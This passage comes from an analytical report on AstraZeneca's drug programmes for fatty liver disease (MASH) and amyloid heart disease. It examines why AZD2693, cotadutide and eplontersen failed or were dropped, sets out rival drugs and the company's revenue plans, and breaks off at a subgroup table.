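Armisen and colleagues confirmed that AZD2693 lowered PNPLA3 in human liver cells and in mice carrying the human gene. They then ran two placebo-controlled trials in people with two copies of the variant. In one, overweight but otherwise healthy volunteers received a single dose of 2 mg to 110 mg. In the other, people whose livers were at least 7% fat received three monthly injections of 25 mg, 50 mg or 80 mg. The repeat-dose trial enrolled 74 people, according to AstraZeneca's *A Phase 1, Double Blind, Randomised, Placebo-Controlled, Multi-centre, Multiple Ascending Dose Study*.

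At 80 mg, the drug cut PNPLA3 messenger RNA in the liver by 89%. The protein fell by 63%, according to the review *Emerging Perspectives in the Diagnosis and Management*. The altered protein resists breakdown, so existing protein may take a long time to clear after production stops.

Liver fat fell more at higher doses. By week 12, it was down 7.6% on 25 mg and 12.2% on 50 mg, after subtracting the change on placebo. Polyunsaturated fats in the blood also rose, which could mean that the liver was releasing fats it had been retaining. Two blood markers of inflammation fell. No one stopped treatment because of side effects, and the researchers attributed no serious side effects to the drug.

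These results showed that AZD2693 reached its target, but the effect on liver fat was small. If the figures are relative changes, as is usual in such trials, a liver that was 20% fat would drop to between 17% and 18% on 50 mg. At the same point in its phase 2 trial, resmetirom had reduced liver fat by about 22 percentage points more than placebo, nearly twice the effect of AZD2693. A MASH drug can work without removing fat, and silencing PNPLA3 might have improved the kind of fat in the liver more than it reduced the amount. But AstraZeneca went into phase 2 without evidence that its drug could match the best MASH drugs.

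### FORTUNA

FORTUNA began in March 2023. It admitted adults with F2 or F3 scarring, an activity score of at least 4 and one or two copies of the variant. According to Syfrah (2023), a website that reprints trial registry entries, the trial had 164 sites in 22 countries, and patients received a monthly injection of either a placebo or one of two doses of AZD2693.

The main endpoint was MASH resolution on a biopsy after 52 weeks, and improvement in scarring was a secondary endpoint. The EU Clinical Trials Register (2023) shows that AstraZeneca originally planned to enrol 318 patients and to judge the main result only in those with two copies. It enrolled 220, and the later registry entry describes the main endpoint for carriers in general. AstraZeneca's *A study to evaluate AZD2693* lists the trial as complete, with the last main measurements in July 2025, so the company seems to have stopped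 developing the drug after the trial finished.

The trial's size limits what can be concluded from its failure. If the three groups were equal, each had about 73 patients. By a rough calculation, a trial with groups that size would usually detect an effect on MASH resolution as large as resmetirom's (about 20 percentage points), but would more often than not miss an effect on scarring as large as resmetirom's (about 12 points). An analysis limited to patients with two copies would be even less likely to detect effects of these sizes.

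Public accounts of the trial do not give response rates, which makes the failure hard to interpret. The review *Genetic Predisposition to MASLD* found no published results as of February 2026, and in July Crespo and colleagues described the outcome only as insufficient efficacy. If the drug did nothing, that would cast doubt on the target. But a drug that cleared steatohepatitis in, say, an extra 8% of patients would suggest that the target was right, even though it might have been too weak to sell.

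### The end of the programme

In its third-quarter results in November 2025, AstraZeneca listed the trial as "discontinued due to efficacy", according to Fierce Biotech's *AstraZeneca drops MASH drug over disappointing phase 2 data*.

AstraZeneca gave a second reason on 21 November in a *Notification of discontinuation of a paediatric development*, a European Medicines Agency form that companies file when they abandon plans to study a drug in children. The company cited both a lack of efficacy and "an unfavourable benefit-risk profile".

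The second phrase may add little to the first, because a drug with no clear benefit isn't worth even mild side effects. But the phrase could also mean that FORTUNA revealed a safety problem. In phase 1, higher doses of AZD2693 raised liver enzymes in the blood, a possible sign of injured liver cells. *Emerging Perspectives* reports that the increases stayed within acceptable limits, though small increases might be more concerning over a year in people with liver disease. AstraZeneca's brief explanation on the form does not mention liver enzymes or any other specific harm.

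Silencing PNPLA3 for years might harm the heart. *Current Drug Development Pipeline* describes a study of inherited differences between people that linked weaker PNPLA3 function to more coronary heart disease and heart attacks. No trial has shown that a drug against PNPLA3 causes either, but any company developing one for long-term use would need to check.

### AZD7503 and HSD17B13

AstraZeneca had also been working with Ionis on AZD7503, which silences the gene HSD17B13. The protein made from this gene also sits on fat droplets in liver cells and helps process vitamin A.

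The genetic evidence for HSD17B13 is closer to a test of a drug than the evidence for PNPLA3. In 2018 researchers reported that people with a variant that disables the HSD17B13 protein had less chronic liver disease, even if they were obese. About 26% of copies of the gene in European populations have this variant, and Crespo and colleagues associate it with 30% less liver disease and 17% less liver cancer. Carriers have had less working HSD17B13 all their lives, which is roughly what a silencing drug would achieve. No equally common variant shows what happens to people who have the harmful form of PNPLA3 but make little of it.

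The animal evidence is less convincing. Mice without the gene did not get the same protection, according to *Immunological mechanisms and therapeutic targets of fatty liver diseases*. Mice may be a poor guide to what this protein does in people, but the result leaves scientists unsure how losing the protein helps.

AZD7503 did not get far enough to settle the question. AstraZeneca's *A Phase I randomized single-blind placebo-controlled study* describes a safety trial of the drug in 40 people with suspected MASH. Fierce Biotech reported that AstraZeneca dropped AZD7503 in its first-quarter results for 2024 as part of a "strategic portfolio prioritization", along with two drugs for other diseases. The company preferred to spend its money elsewhere and did not say that AZD7503 had failed to work, so the decision is little evidence for or against HSD17B13 as a target.

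### Rival drugs against the two genes

Other companies are still working on both genes. Crespo and colleagues list the drugs below as active or newly licensed as of May 2026. The entry for GSK4532990 is more recent.

| Drug | Gene | Company | Stage | Evidence or current test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARO-PNPLA3 | PNPLA3 | Madrigal | Planning phase 2 | Liver fat down by about 40% at the best dose |
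| Pivicasiran | PNPLA3 | Regeneron and Alnylam | Phase 2a | Tested with and without a GLP-1 or GIP drug |
| LY3849891 | PNPLA3 | Eli Lilly | Phase 1 | Safety and liver fat |
| PF-07853578 | PNPLA3 | Pfizer | Phase 1 | A pill, tested in volunteers |
| GSK4532990 | HSD17B13 | GSK | Phase 2b completed | Lower HSD17B13 and liver enzymes in an earlier trial |
| Rapirosiran | HSD17B13 | Regeneron and Alnylam | Phase 2 | Lower HSD17B13 in liver biopsies |

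Amgen also tested a PNPLA3 drug, AMG 609, but the review *Genomic medicine in hepatology* lists it as discontinued. Including AZD2693, at least six drugs have reached human trials against a gene that any company could read about in 2008. Sharon Barr described this problem when explaining the insitro deal. A good target that only AstraZeneca and insitro knew about would be worth more to AstraZeneca than another PNPLA3 drug.

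ARO-PNPLA3 has the most encouraging published results of the drugs against PNPLA3. Arrowhead developed this siRNA, and Johnson & Johnson tested it for a time. *Genetic Predisposition to MASLD* reports that in phase 1, liver fat fell by up to 40% within 12 weeks in people with two copies of the variant, and the effect lasted for 24 weeks. People with one copy did not benefit. The largest reduction was 39% in other accounts, after subtracting the change in the placebo group, and 46% in the company's announcement.

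In May 2026, six months after AstraZeneca gave up on AZD2693, Madrigal licensed ARO-PNPLA3 in a deal worth up to $1 billion. A company with long experience of MASH therefore still thought the target worth pursuing, and BioSpace's *Madrigal picks up another siRNA asset for MASH* reports that it was discussing the design of a phase 2 trial with the FDA. But no PNPLA3 drug has yet shown a clear benefit on biopsy in a published trial, and BioPharm International noted in May that it was still unknown whether one would.

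If these drugs work only in people with two copies, they will suit only about 2 million Americans, assuming the 30% figure holds for the roughly 7 million with moderate to advanced scarring. Doctors would need a genetic test to find them, which takes a single blood or saliva sample.

GSK4532990 is the most advanced of the HSD17B13 drugs. In an earlier trial, it cut the gene's messenger RNA by 78.6% on average, according to the review *Predicting response to GLP-1–based therapy in MASLD/MASH*. Crespo and colleagues report a 93.4% cut, perhaps for the highest dose, and a 42.3% fall in ALT, an enzyme that leaks from injured liver cells.

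GSK has since tested the drug in HORIZON, a placebo-controlled trial in 284 patients with F3 scarring or cirrhosis. The trial's two main endpoints are fibrosis improvement and MASH resolution after 52 weeks in the patients with F3 scarring. GSK lists the trial as completed in October 2026 but had not posted results by 11 November. Those results could be more useful than FORTUNA's for judging genetic evidence, because there is a natural human experiment for HSD17B13 but not for PNPLA3.

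### Why AZD2693 may have failed

Crespo and colleagues suggest that AstraZeneca may have treated patients too late, when their scars were hard to reverse. The variant acts from birth, so it has had decades to do damage by the time a patient has F3 scarring.

Late treatment could explain a poor result on scarring, but FORTUNA's main endpoint was MASH resolution, which does not require scars to heal. Semaglutide resolved MASH in many patients at the same stages of scarring, so a drug can clear steatohepatitis at those stages, though AZD2693 may need to be started earlier.

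The trial may also have been too short. Resmetirom had a clear effect on MASH resolution after 52 weeks, the same length as FORTUNA, but silencing PNPLA3 might work more slowly because the altered protein has to clear before the droplets can shrink and the inflammation can settle. The benefit of efruxifermin, one of the FGF21 drugs, grew between the first and second biopsies, so a second year might have helped AZD2693 too. However, the small fall in liver fat during phase 1 gave little reason to expect a large delayed benefit.

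AZD2693 may also have been the wrong way to correct the variant. Even at the dose that cut messenger RNA by 89%, more than a third of the protein remained, and that may have been enough to keep tying up CGI-58. Silencing the gene can't restore the enzyme's own ability to break down fat. In people with one harmful copy, it removes the normal protein along with the altered one, which might explain why ARO-PNPLA3 did not help them.

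The drug also may not have reached all the cells that matter. AstraZeneca attached it to GalNAc, which carries it into the liver's main cells but not into stellate cells. If the variant promotes scarring from inside stellate cells, AZD2693 would not have affected that process. The siRNAs in the table use similar delivery, so they would have the same weakness, while Pfizer's pill might not. Another drug, AX-2911, corrects PNPLA3 instead of silencing it, and BioWorld reported activity in living animals.

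The remaining possibility is that PNPLA3 affects who gets MASH but has little effect once the disease is established. The variant could double the rate of cirrhosis just by causing more people to develop MASH, or by starting it ten years earlier. The high share of patients with two copies of the variant fits this explanation as well as it fits the idea that the variant keeps driving the disease. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers would need to follow people who already have the same amount of scarring and see whether those with the variant get worse faster.

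Obesity and diabetes are a further complication. The variant makes it harder for the liver to get rid of fat, but much of that fat comes from diet and fat tissue, and silencing the gene doesn't reduce that supply. Crespo and colleagues also suggest that changing one process in liver cells may not be enough once inflammation and scarring are well under way. The pivicasiran trial should help show whether a PNPLA3 drug works better alongside a hormone drug that causes weight loss.

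On the available evidence, AZD2693 is at least as likely to have failed because it was too weak as because PNPLA3 is a bad target. ARO-PNPLA3 reduced liver fat about three times as much in people who also had two copies of the variant. The trials were small and separate, so the true gap could be much narrower, and a larger fall in fat may still not heal scars. If Madrigal's drug clears steatohepatitis in phase 2, that will show that AstraZeneca chose the right target but the wrong molecule. If it removes 40% of liver fat and the biopsies do not improve, the case against PNPLA3 as a target will be much stronger.

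A second failure would mean that insitro cannot choose a target just because a gene is strongly linked to the risk of MASH. The company would also need evidence that the gene still matters in people who already have scarring, and large genetic databases contain far fewer of those people than healthy volunteers.

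## Cotadutide, AZD9550 and the rest of AstraZeneca's pipeline

AstraZeneca has also tried to treat MASH with cotadutide, a daily injection that imitates the hormones GLP-1 and glucagon. In 2022 it began testing the drug in a trial planned for 1,860 patients. It stopped recruiting in 2023, when 45 had joined, and turned to AZD9550, a weekly drug of the same type.

The company thus dropped a MASH drug in each of three years: cotadutide in 2023, AZD7503 in 2024 and AZD2693 in 2025. Its remaining liver drugs are at an early stage. AstraZeneca's *Clinical Trials Appendix* (2026) counts 197 research projects as of 10 February, and only two have MASH or cirrhosis as their stated use.

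### What glucagon does in the liver

The pancreas releases glucagon when blood sugar falls, for example between meals. Liver cells respond by breaking down glycogen, their store of sugar, and releasing glucose into the blood. They also burn more fatty acids and make less new fat, which is why glucagon interests MASH researchers.

Glucagon alone would be a risky treatment because it raises blood sugar, and many people with MASH have diabetes. Drug developers therefore combine it with GLP-1, whose effect on insulin offsets the rise. The review *New Developments in Pharmacological Treatment of Obesity and Type 2 Diabetes* adds that glucagon itself reduces appetite and has a favourable effect on how much energy the body uses.

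Cotadutide is a single chain of 39 amino acids that activates both receptors. It resembles oxyntomodulin, a natural gut hormone that acts on the same two, according to the review *The evolving therapeutic landscape of gut-pancreatic peptide signalling in metabolic disorders*. *Targeting mitochondrial homeostasis in the treatment of non-alcoholic fatty liver disease* reports that in mice, the drug's action on the glucagon receptor improved the turnover of mitochondria, the structures in which cells burn fat.

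Researchers then looked for the same effect in people. *Cotadutide promotes glycogenolysis in people with overweight or obesity* describes a trial that compared cotadutide with placebo and with liraglutide, an older daily drug that imitates only GLP-1. After 35 days, liver glycogen and fat had fallen more on cotadutide than on placebo or liraglutide. The extra fall in glycogen is good evidence that the drug activated glucagon receptors in human livers. The trial was too short to show whether cotadutide affects liver scarring.

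### Cotadutide's early liver results

The largest cotadutide trial followed 834 people for 54 weeks. They had obesity and type 2 diabetes but were not selected for having MASH. *Therapeutic Mechanisms and Clinical Effects of Glucagon-like Peptide 1 Receptor Agonists* reports that the liver enzyme ALT fell by 14% on the 300 µg dose and 3% on liraglutide, and rose by 1% on placebo.

The evidence on scarring was weaker. The trial used FIB-4, a score that estimates scarring from a patient's age, platelet count and two liver enzymes. The score fell slightly on cotadutide and rose slightly on placebo, but the difference between cotadutide and liraglutide could easily be due to chance. FIB-4 can also change when liver enzyme levels do, even if the scarring stays the same.

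A smaller trial, PROXYMO, tested the drug in 74 people with biopsy-confirmed MASH and F1 to F3 scarring. *Innovative Drugs First Implemented in Type 2 Diabetes Mellitus and Obesity* reports that after 19 weeks on 600 µg, liver fat had fallen by 5.0% (probably percentage points) and ALT by 23.5 units per litre. Blood-based estimates of scarring also improved.

Cotadutide also seemed to help the kidneys. In a 26-week trial of 248 adults with diabetes and kidney disease, protein in the urine, a sign of kidney damage, fell by 46% on the highest dose, according to *The evolving therapeutic landscape*. Patients lost up to 6.5% of their weight, compared with 2.1% on placebo. Patients on semaglutide lost 10.5% in ESSENCE, but that trial lasted much longer, and people with diabetes tend to lose less weight on these drugs.

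### The trial that AstraZeneca stopped

AstraZeneca moved cotadutide into a combined phase 2 and phase 3 trial, PROXYMO-ADVANCE, in July 2022. The trial enrolled patients with F2 or F3 scarring and an activity score of at least 4, and treated them for 48 weeks. AstraZeneca planned to start with 300 patients and then add 1,560 more.

In April 2023 the company ended the programme. Pascal Soriot, AstraZeneca's chief executive, said that the clinical data were good but that a daily injection "is not very convenient for patients", according to Fierce Biotech's *AstraZeneca dumps $855M, near-approval rare disease drug after talks with regulators*. The company preferred to focus on the weekly AZD9550.

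The explanation is believable. Semaglutide and survodutide, both weekly injections, were already in MASH trials, and a patient choosing between similar drugs would have little reason to pick a daily injection.

Slow recruitment may also have contributed. In about nine months the trial had enrolled 45 people, or five a month. At that pace the first 300 would have taken five years, though trials usually recruit faster once all their sites are open. AstraZeneca had expected to screen four people for each one it accepted. By the end it had screened 586 and accepted 54, though some of the others may still have been in screening when recruitment stopped.

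The trial enrolled 54 patients rather than 45, probably because people already in screening were allowed to join. AstraZeneca kept the trial going for these patients and reported their results in its *Clinical Study Report Synopsis* (2024). The group sizes below come from jRCT's *A Phase II Randomized, Double-blind, Placebo-controlled, Proof-of-Concept Study* (2022), an entry in Japan's trial registry that the company later updated.

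| Result at 48 weeks | Cotadutide 300 µg | Cotadutide 600 µg | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 17 | 18 | 19 |
| MASH resolution | 35.3% (6 people) | 44.4% (8) | 26.3% (5) |
| Fibrosis improvement | 5.9% (1 person) | 61.1% (11) | 21.1% (4) |

At the higher dose, the difference from placebo on fibrosis was 40.1 percentage points (confidence interval 8.1 to 64.8), more than three times the difference for resmetirom.

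There are good reasons to doubt a figure that large. Only one of the 17 patients on half the dose improved, a smaller share than on placebo, and a real effect would rarely go from nothing to 61% when the dose doubles. Across both doses, scarring improved in 12 of 35 patients (34%), compared with 21% on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

A third of the patients had no second biopsy, and the analysis counted them as failures. AstraZeneca says similar proportions of each group completed each step. If so, about 12 of the 18 patients on the higher dose had a second biopsy, and scarring improved in 11 of them. No MASH drug has come close to that rate in a larger trial, so part of the improvement is probably due to chance in which part of the liver the needle sampled.

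On the higher dose of cotadutide, scarring improved in 11 people and steatohepatitis cleared in eight. This is also unusual, because hormone drugs normally clear steatohepatitis more often than they reduce scarring, as semaglutide did in ESSENCE. A strong direct effect on scars could explain the cotadutide result, but so could chance in a group of 18.

Side effects were common but familiar. Across both doses, 40% of patients had nausea and 31% vomited. About 14% stopped treatment because of side effects, compared with 5% on placebo. Heart rate also rose more on the drug than on placebo, which matters for people at high risk of heart disease.

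AstraZeneca dropped cotadutide without these biopsy results, more than a year before it finished collecting the data in July 2024, so the decision is weak evidence about whether the drug worked. Cotadutide's history also does not support the company's statement that researchers have struggled to find the causes of MASH, because the drug acted on two well-known hormone receptors and AstraZeneca's stated objection was to the injection schedule.

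### AZD9550, the weekly replacement

AZD9550 also imitates GLP-1 and glucagon, but patients inject it once a week. When AstraZeneca made the switch, a spokesperson said the cotadutide results supported the company's belief in combining the two hormones (Bratulic, 2023, *AstraZeneca ends development of daily GLP-1/glucagon co-agonist cotadutide*). The company expected the combination to improve metabolism and reduce scarring, partly by acting directly on the liver.

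In November 2025, Fierce Biotech still counted a GLP-1 drug in early trials among AstraZeneca's MASH projects. Three months later, the company itself listed AZD9550 only for obesity, in combination with AZD6234. AZD6234 imitates amylin, a hormone that the pancreas releases with insulin and that helps people feel full.

Close Concerns, a firm that follows the diabetes and obesity industry, describes ASCEND, a 360-person phase 2b trial of the combination. AstraZeneca expected results in the second half of 2026. The trial is in obesity, so its results would not show the combination's effect on scarring.

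AstraZeneca is also testing how people with damaged livers process the two drugs. *A Phase I, Multicentre, Single-Dose, Non-Randomised, Open-Label, Parallel-Group Study* lists 28 participants, some with severe liver impairment, who each receive a single dose. Companies run such trials to find out whether people with poor liver function need a different dose. The results would help if AstraZeneca later tested AZD9550 in cirrhosis, but a company could run the same trial just to check the safety of an obesity drug.

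AZD9550 would reach the MASH market late. Boehringer Ingelheim's survodutide acts on the same two receptors and is already in a large phase 3 trial. To compete, AstraZeneca's drug would need to be better tolerated, cause more weight loss or work better in combination. Being late does let the company learn from the survodutide trial whether glucagon adds any benefit for scarred livers before paying for a large trial of its own.

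### AZD2389 and AZD3974

AZD2389 is AstraZeneca's most advanced drug that targets scarring directly. It blocks fibroblast activation protein (FAP), an enzyme that healthy livers make very little of. Active scar-forming cells make much more, so a drug against FAP should act mainly where scars are forming. FAP also cuts and inactivates FGF21, the hormone that efruxifermin and its rivals imitate, so blocking FAP might make the body's own FGF21 last longer.

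Nobody has shown that blocking FAP heals scars in people. The enzyme is abundant in scar tissue, but it may be a result of scarring rather than a cause. Gilead's drug selonsertib blocked a target that was also active in diseased livers, and it made no visible difference.

The first phase 2a trial of AZD2389 was small, with a planned enrolment of 40 people with liver scarring or compensated cirrhosis, including about 18 with presumed MASH, according to AstraZeneca's *A Phase 2a, Randomised, Single-blind, Placebo-controlled Study to Evaluate the Safety*. Fierce Biotech expected results in late 2025, but AstraZeneca does not appear to have published any.

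AstraZeneca did start a larger trial, BRAVO, on 7 May 2026 and plans to enrol 104 people with steatotic liver disease and advanced scarring, according to its *A Phase IIa, Randomised, Double-blind, Placebo-controlled Study to Evaluate the Safety*. The trial was recruiting in August, and the company expects to finish it in July 2027. Starting BRAVO suggests that nothing in the earlier data made AstraZeneca want to stop. It doesn't show that the drug reduced scarring, since a company may go ahead because a drug was safe and blocked its target.

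BRAVO is unlikely to settle that either. It measures safety and the drug's effects on the body, and is scheduled to take 14 months, including recruitment. Most participants therefore can't take the drug for a year, the period over which resmetirom was tested. If BRAVO goes well, a longer phase 2 trial with biopsies might run until about 2030 and a phase 3 trial until 2033 or 2034.

AZD3974 is at an even earlier stage, having entered phase 1 for cirrhosis between November 2025 and February 2026. AstraZeneca's list describes it only as having an "anti-inflammatory and anti-fibrotic mechanism", but names the targets of many drugs listed near it. The company may be keeping AZD3974's target secret from competitors, which would fit Sharon Barr's concern about published targets.

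### Zibotentan with dapagliflozin

Zibotentan takes a different approach to cirrhosis by blocking the receptor through which endothelin, a natural chemical signal, narrows blood vessels. In cirrhosis, scar tissue and narrowed vessels both raise the pressure in the portal vein. If the vessels relax, the pressure should fall, and patients might have less bleeding and less fluid in the abdomen even if their scarring doesn't change.

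Drugs of this type make the body retain fluid, which is a serious drawback in people who already tend to accumulate it. AstraZeneca therefore adds dapagliflozin, its pill for diabetes and heart failure, which makes the kidneys pass more sugar, salt and water into the urine.

The main phase 2 trial has 205 participants with cirrhosis and signs of high portal pressure, according to AstraZeneca. In the second part, some patients take dapagliflozin alone and others add one of three doses of zibotentan, which should separate the effects of the two drugs. AstraZeneca also lists a 73-participant trial that compares the combination with zibotentan alone and with placebo, so it can show whether dapagliflozin limits zibotentan's side effects.

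AstraZeneca does not appear to have published efficacy results from either trial. Its February list includes the combination in phase 3 for chronic kidney disease but not for cirrhosis, with no reason given. The company may have stopped the cirrhosis work or may be waiting to decide.

The table shows the latest available position of each programme.

| Drug | What it does | Use and stage | Results |
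|---|---|---|---|
| AZD9550 with AZD6234 | Imitates GLP-1, glucagon and amylin | Obesity, phase 2b | Due in the second half of 2026 |
| AZD2389 | Blocks FAP, an enzyme in scar tissue | Advanced liver scarring, phase 2a | None known from the first trial; BRAVO due July 2027 |
| AZD3974 | Undisclosed action on inflammation and scarring | Cirrhosis, phase 1 | None known |
| Zibotentan with dapagliflozin | Relaxes blood vessels and limits fluid retention | Cirrhosis, phase 2; not on the February 2026 list for this use | None known |

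### The heart and metabolic business

Liver drugs are a small part of AstraZeneca's business, and its biggest product, dapagliflozin, is losing patent protection. The company sells it as Farxiga for type 2 diabetes, heart failure and kidney disease. Close Concerns' *AZ 4Q25* (2026) puts the drug's 2025 sales at $8.4 billion and says AstraZeneca expected to lose US exclusivity in 2026. Sales in the third quarter of that year fell 25% to $1.65 billion, according to pharmaphorum's *AZ seeking $1.5bn in annual savings by end-2029* (2026).

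AstraZeneca has several drugs that could replace part of that income:

- **Elecoglipron** is a pill that activates the GLP-1 receptor. It succeeded in two phase 2b trials, VISTA and SOLSTICE, and is entering phase 3 for obesity and type 2 diabetes, according to a company statement carried by HFSA (2026), the Heart Failure Society of America.
- **Baxdrostat** lowers blood pressure by reducing aldosterone, a hormone that makes the kidneys hold on to salt. Regulators were reviewing it for hypertension in February 2026. By July, AstraZeneca (2026) was using the brand name Baxfendy and listed a filing in Japan.
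- **Laroprovstat** is a pill that blocks PCSK9, a protein that keeps LDL cholesterol in the blood. It is in phase 3, with the main results due in 2027.

Soriot wants to sell such drugs both together and separately. In AstraZeneca's third-quarter report for 2023, he discussed using elecoglipron, which the company had just licensed, alone and in combinations. AstraZeneca is already testing dapagliflozin in phase 3 trials with baxdrostat, with zibotentan and with balcinrenone, a drug for heart failure and kidney disease.

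This makes medical sense because the same patients often have obesity, high blood pressure, kidney disease and heart failure. It also makes commercial sense because, once generic dapagliflozin is on sale, AstraZeneca can charge more only for something the generic doesn't offer, such as a single pill that also contains a newer drug.

A drug that healed liver scars would fit the same plan. AstraZeneca could combine it with elecoglipron, which would reduce the fat reaching the liver while the new drug treated the existing damage. The company has not publicly linked the insitro deal to any such combination, but a new MASH target would be worth more to a company that also owns an obesity pill.

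### The $80 billion target

AstraZeneca wants annual revenue of $80 billion by 2030. The company said in July that it was on track (AstraZeneca, 2026), and executives have stood by the figure since 2024 despite several clinical setbacks (Fidler, 2026, *Earnings roundup*).

The $80 billion target looks reachable without revenue from MASH drugs. Revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was $46.9 billion, according to Eastmoney's *阿斯利康第三季度营业利润同比增长26%* (2026). If the fourth quarter matches the average of the first three, revenue for the year will be about $62.5 billion. Reaching $80 billion four years later would take growth of a little over 6% a year. On a results call published by AstraZeneca (2026), Soriot said that revenue grew 6% in the first half of 2026, or 11% excluding Farxiga and Brilinta, a heart drug that also faces generics.

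Any drug from the insitro deal would arrive too late to count towards the $80 billion, so the deal makes more sense as preparation for the decade after 2030. Pharmaphorum reports that the cancer drugs Lynparza, Imfinzi and Tagrisso will lose protection between now and the mid-2030s. AstraZeneca also plans to cut its annual costs by $1.5 billion by the end of 2029 and put the savings into research. The $40 million upfront payment to insitro is less than 3% of one year's savings.

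### A gap in late-stage MASH drugs

AstraZeneca has no phase 3 drug for MASH, and none of the major phase 3 results it listed for 2026 and 2027 is in fatty liver disease. Its two drugs aimed directly at liver scarring, AZD2389 and AZD3974, are years from a trial that could support approval, and neither has shown a benefit on biopsy.

The insitro deal is a slow way to fill this gap. Buying a late-stage drug would be faster, as GSK, Roche and Novo Nordisk did with the FGF21 drugs in 2025. All three bought before AstraZeneca announced that AZD2693 had failed, so AstraZeneca may still have been hoping for a MASH drug of its own at the time.

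The gap also doesn't fully explain the choice, because AstraZeneca lacks late-stage drugs for many diseases and was already working on scarring before it hired insitro. If AZD2389 succeeds, it could be on sale several years before any drug from the deal, and drugs aimed at insitro's targets would then have to help patients whom AZD2389 doesn't. If AZD2389 fails, AstraZeneca will have little left in MASH besides AZD3974 and whatever insitro finds.

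AstraZeneca already sells heart failure drugs and has early programmes in dilated cardiomyopathy, but its largest recent effort in heart muscle disease, eplontersen, failed in its main trial in 2026.

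## Eplontersen: AstraZeneca's failed trial in amyloid heart disease

Eplontersen is a monthly injection that stops the liver from making most of its transthyretin, the protein that builds up in the heart in transthyretin amyloid cardiomyopathy (ATTR-CM). AstraZeneca developed it with Ionis, its partner on AZD2693. In July 2026 the companies announced that the drug had failed in CARDIO-TTRansform, the largest trial so far in this disease. Eplontersen cut transthyretin in patients' blood by about 70%, but patients on it did not have clearly fewer cardiovascular deaths and hospital visits than those on placebo. Three months later AstraZeneca hired insitro to look for new targets in heart muscle disease.

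Unlike AZD2693, eplontersen acted on a target that other companies had already proven. More than half of the patients who joined its trial were taking another drug against the same protein.

### How transthyretin damages the heart

In ATTR-CM, the four-part protein transthyretin breaks apart, and the misfolded pieces build up between the heart's muscle cells as fibres called amyloid. Over years the heart's walls thicken and stiffen, so it fills poorly and pumps less blood with each beat. Amyloid can also disrupt the electrical signals that control the heart's rhythm. Patients become breathless and tired, and their legs swell. Doctors often miss the cause because the disease looks much like ordinary heart failure. AstraZeneca's *Update on CARDIO-TTRansform Phase III trial for Wainua (eplontersen)* (2026) estimates that 300,000 to 500,000 people worldwide have the disease.

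Drugs can slow this process at two points. A stabiliser is a pill that binds to the unit of four and makes it less likely to come apart, without changing how much transthyretin the liver makes. A silencer acts earlier. It reduces how much transthyretin the liver makes, so there is less to misfold. Because transthyretin carries vitamin A, patients in the eplontersen trial also took a vitamin A supplement.

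Neither type of drug removes the amyloid already in the heart, and each reduces the amount of new amyloid the other can prevent. Suppose, for illustration, that a stabiliser prevents 80% of new amyloid and a silencer prevents 70%. In an untreated patient who would form 100 units of amyloid, the silencer prevents 70. In a patient already on the stabiliser, only 20 units would form, and the silencer prevents 14 of them.

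The FDA has approved three drugs for ATTR-CM:

| Drug | Company | Type | How patients take it | US approval for ATTR-CM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tafamidis (Vyndamax) | Pfizer | Stabiliser | Capsule once a day | 2019 |
| Acoramidis (Attruby) | BridgeBio | Stabiliser | Tablets twice a day | 2024 |
| Vutrisiran (Amvuttra) | Alnylam | Silencer | Injection every three months | 2025 |

In a trial that Maurer and colleagues published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 2018, 441 people took tafamidis or a placebo for 30 months. About 30% of those on tafamidis died, compared with 43% of those on placebo. According to AJMC (2026), an American journal on managed care, the trial reshaped the standard treatment for the disease. The result also made later drugs harder to test, because researchers could hardly ask patients to go without a pill that prolongs life.

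AstraZeneca was relying on eplontersen to compete by giving an added benefit to patients who also took stabilisers, according to pharmaphorum's *AZ, Ionis hit by unexpected Wainua trial failure*. Patients who only wanted a silencer could already get vutrisiran, which requires four injections a year, compared with about thirteen for eplontersen.

### CARDIO-TTRansform

The trial enrolled patients from March 2020 to July 2023 at 130 sites in 20 countries. Its main analysis covered 1,432 people with an average age of 76. Nine in ten were men, and about 15% had inherited an unstable form of transthyretin. Researchers randomly assigned them to 45 mg of eplontersen or a placebo every four weeks for 140 weeks, in addition to whatever their doctors prescribed. AstraZeneca reported that 57% of each group was taking a stabiliser at the start and another 24% began one during the trial, bringing the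 total to about four in five patients.

The main endpoint combined cardiovascular deaths with cardiovascular events, defined as hospital stays for heart failure, heart attack, stroke or an abnormal heart rhythm, and urgent visits for heart failure. Repeat events in the same patient were counted separately, so the researchers reported a rate ratio, which is interpreted like a hazard ratio but includes those repeat events.

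| Result up to week 140 | Eplontersen (715 patients) | Placebo (717 patients) | Comparison (confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main endpoint, total events | 381 | 392 | Rate ratio 0.89 (0.73 to 1.09) |
| Cardiovascular deaths in that total | 74 | 70 | |
| Other cardiovascular events in that total | 307 | 322 | |
| Deaths from any cause | 111 | 130 | Hazard ratio 0.77 (0.60 to 0.99) |
| Change in six-minute walk | −27.5 m | −47.3 m | Difference 19.7 m (9.9 to 29.6) |

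The raw totals differ by only 3%. The rate ratio shows a larger reduction of 11%, partly because the analysis adjusts for how ill patients were at the start, when the eplontersen group had a few more people with badly strained hearts. The ratio's confidence interval includes 1, so the trial failed.

Cardiovascular events in the placebo group were about as frequent as the trial's designers had expected, so a lack of events does not explain the failure. The designers had expected about 0.48 events per placebo patient and cardiovascular deaths in 8.7% of patients. The placebo group had 0.45 events per patient, and 9.8% died of cardiovascular causes. At those rates, the trial had a good chance of detecting the 20% reduction its designers hoped for. A reduction that large is still within the confidence interval, so the result makes it unlikely but does not rule it out.

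Patients on eplontersen lost less walking distance than those on placebo, and their quality of life declined less. These results are encouraging, but they don't count as proof because the main endpoint failed. The researchers had agreed to test the endpoints in a fixed order, starting with the main one, and to claim no successes after the first failure.

The difference in deaths is harder to interpret. Nineteen fewer people died on eplontersen, but cardiovascular deaths were almost equal, at 85 and 86, once the researchers included those left out of the main analysis. Nearly all of the difference therefore came from other causes, which a drug against heart amyloid has no obvious way to prevent. Doctors may have misjudged some causes of death in frail people in their late seventies, or the difference may be due to chance.

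Serious adverse events occurred in 58% of patients on eplontersen and 59% on placebo, so side effects do not explain the failure. On the day of the announcement, AstraZeneca's shares fell about 6% and Ionis's nearly 24%, while those of BridgeBio, which sells a stabiliser, rose 15%, according to Morningstar's *Ionis and AstraZeneca*.

### The patients who started without a stabiliser

AstraZeneca and Ionis drew attention to the 613 patients who were not taking a stabiliser when they joined. In this group eplontersen looked effective:

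| Treatment at the start | Patients | Events on eplontersen | Events on placebo | Rate ratio (confidence interval) |
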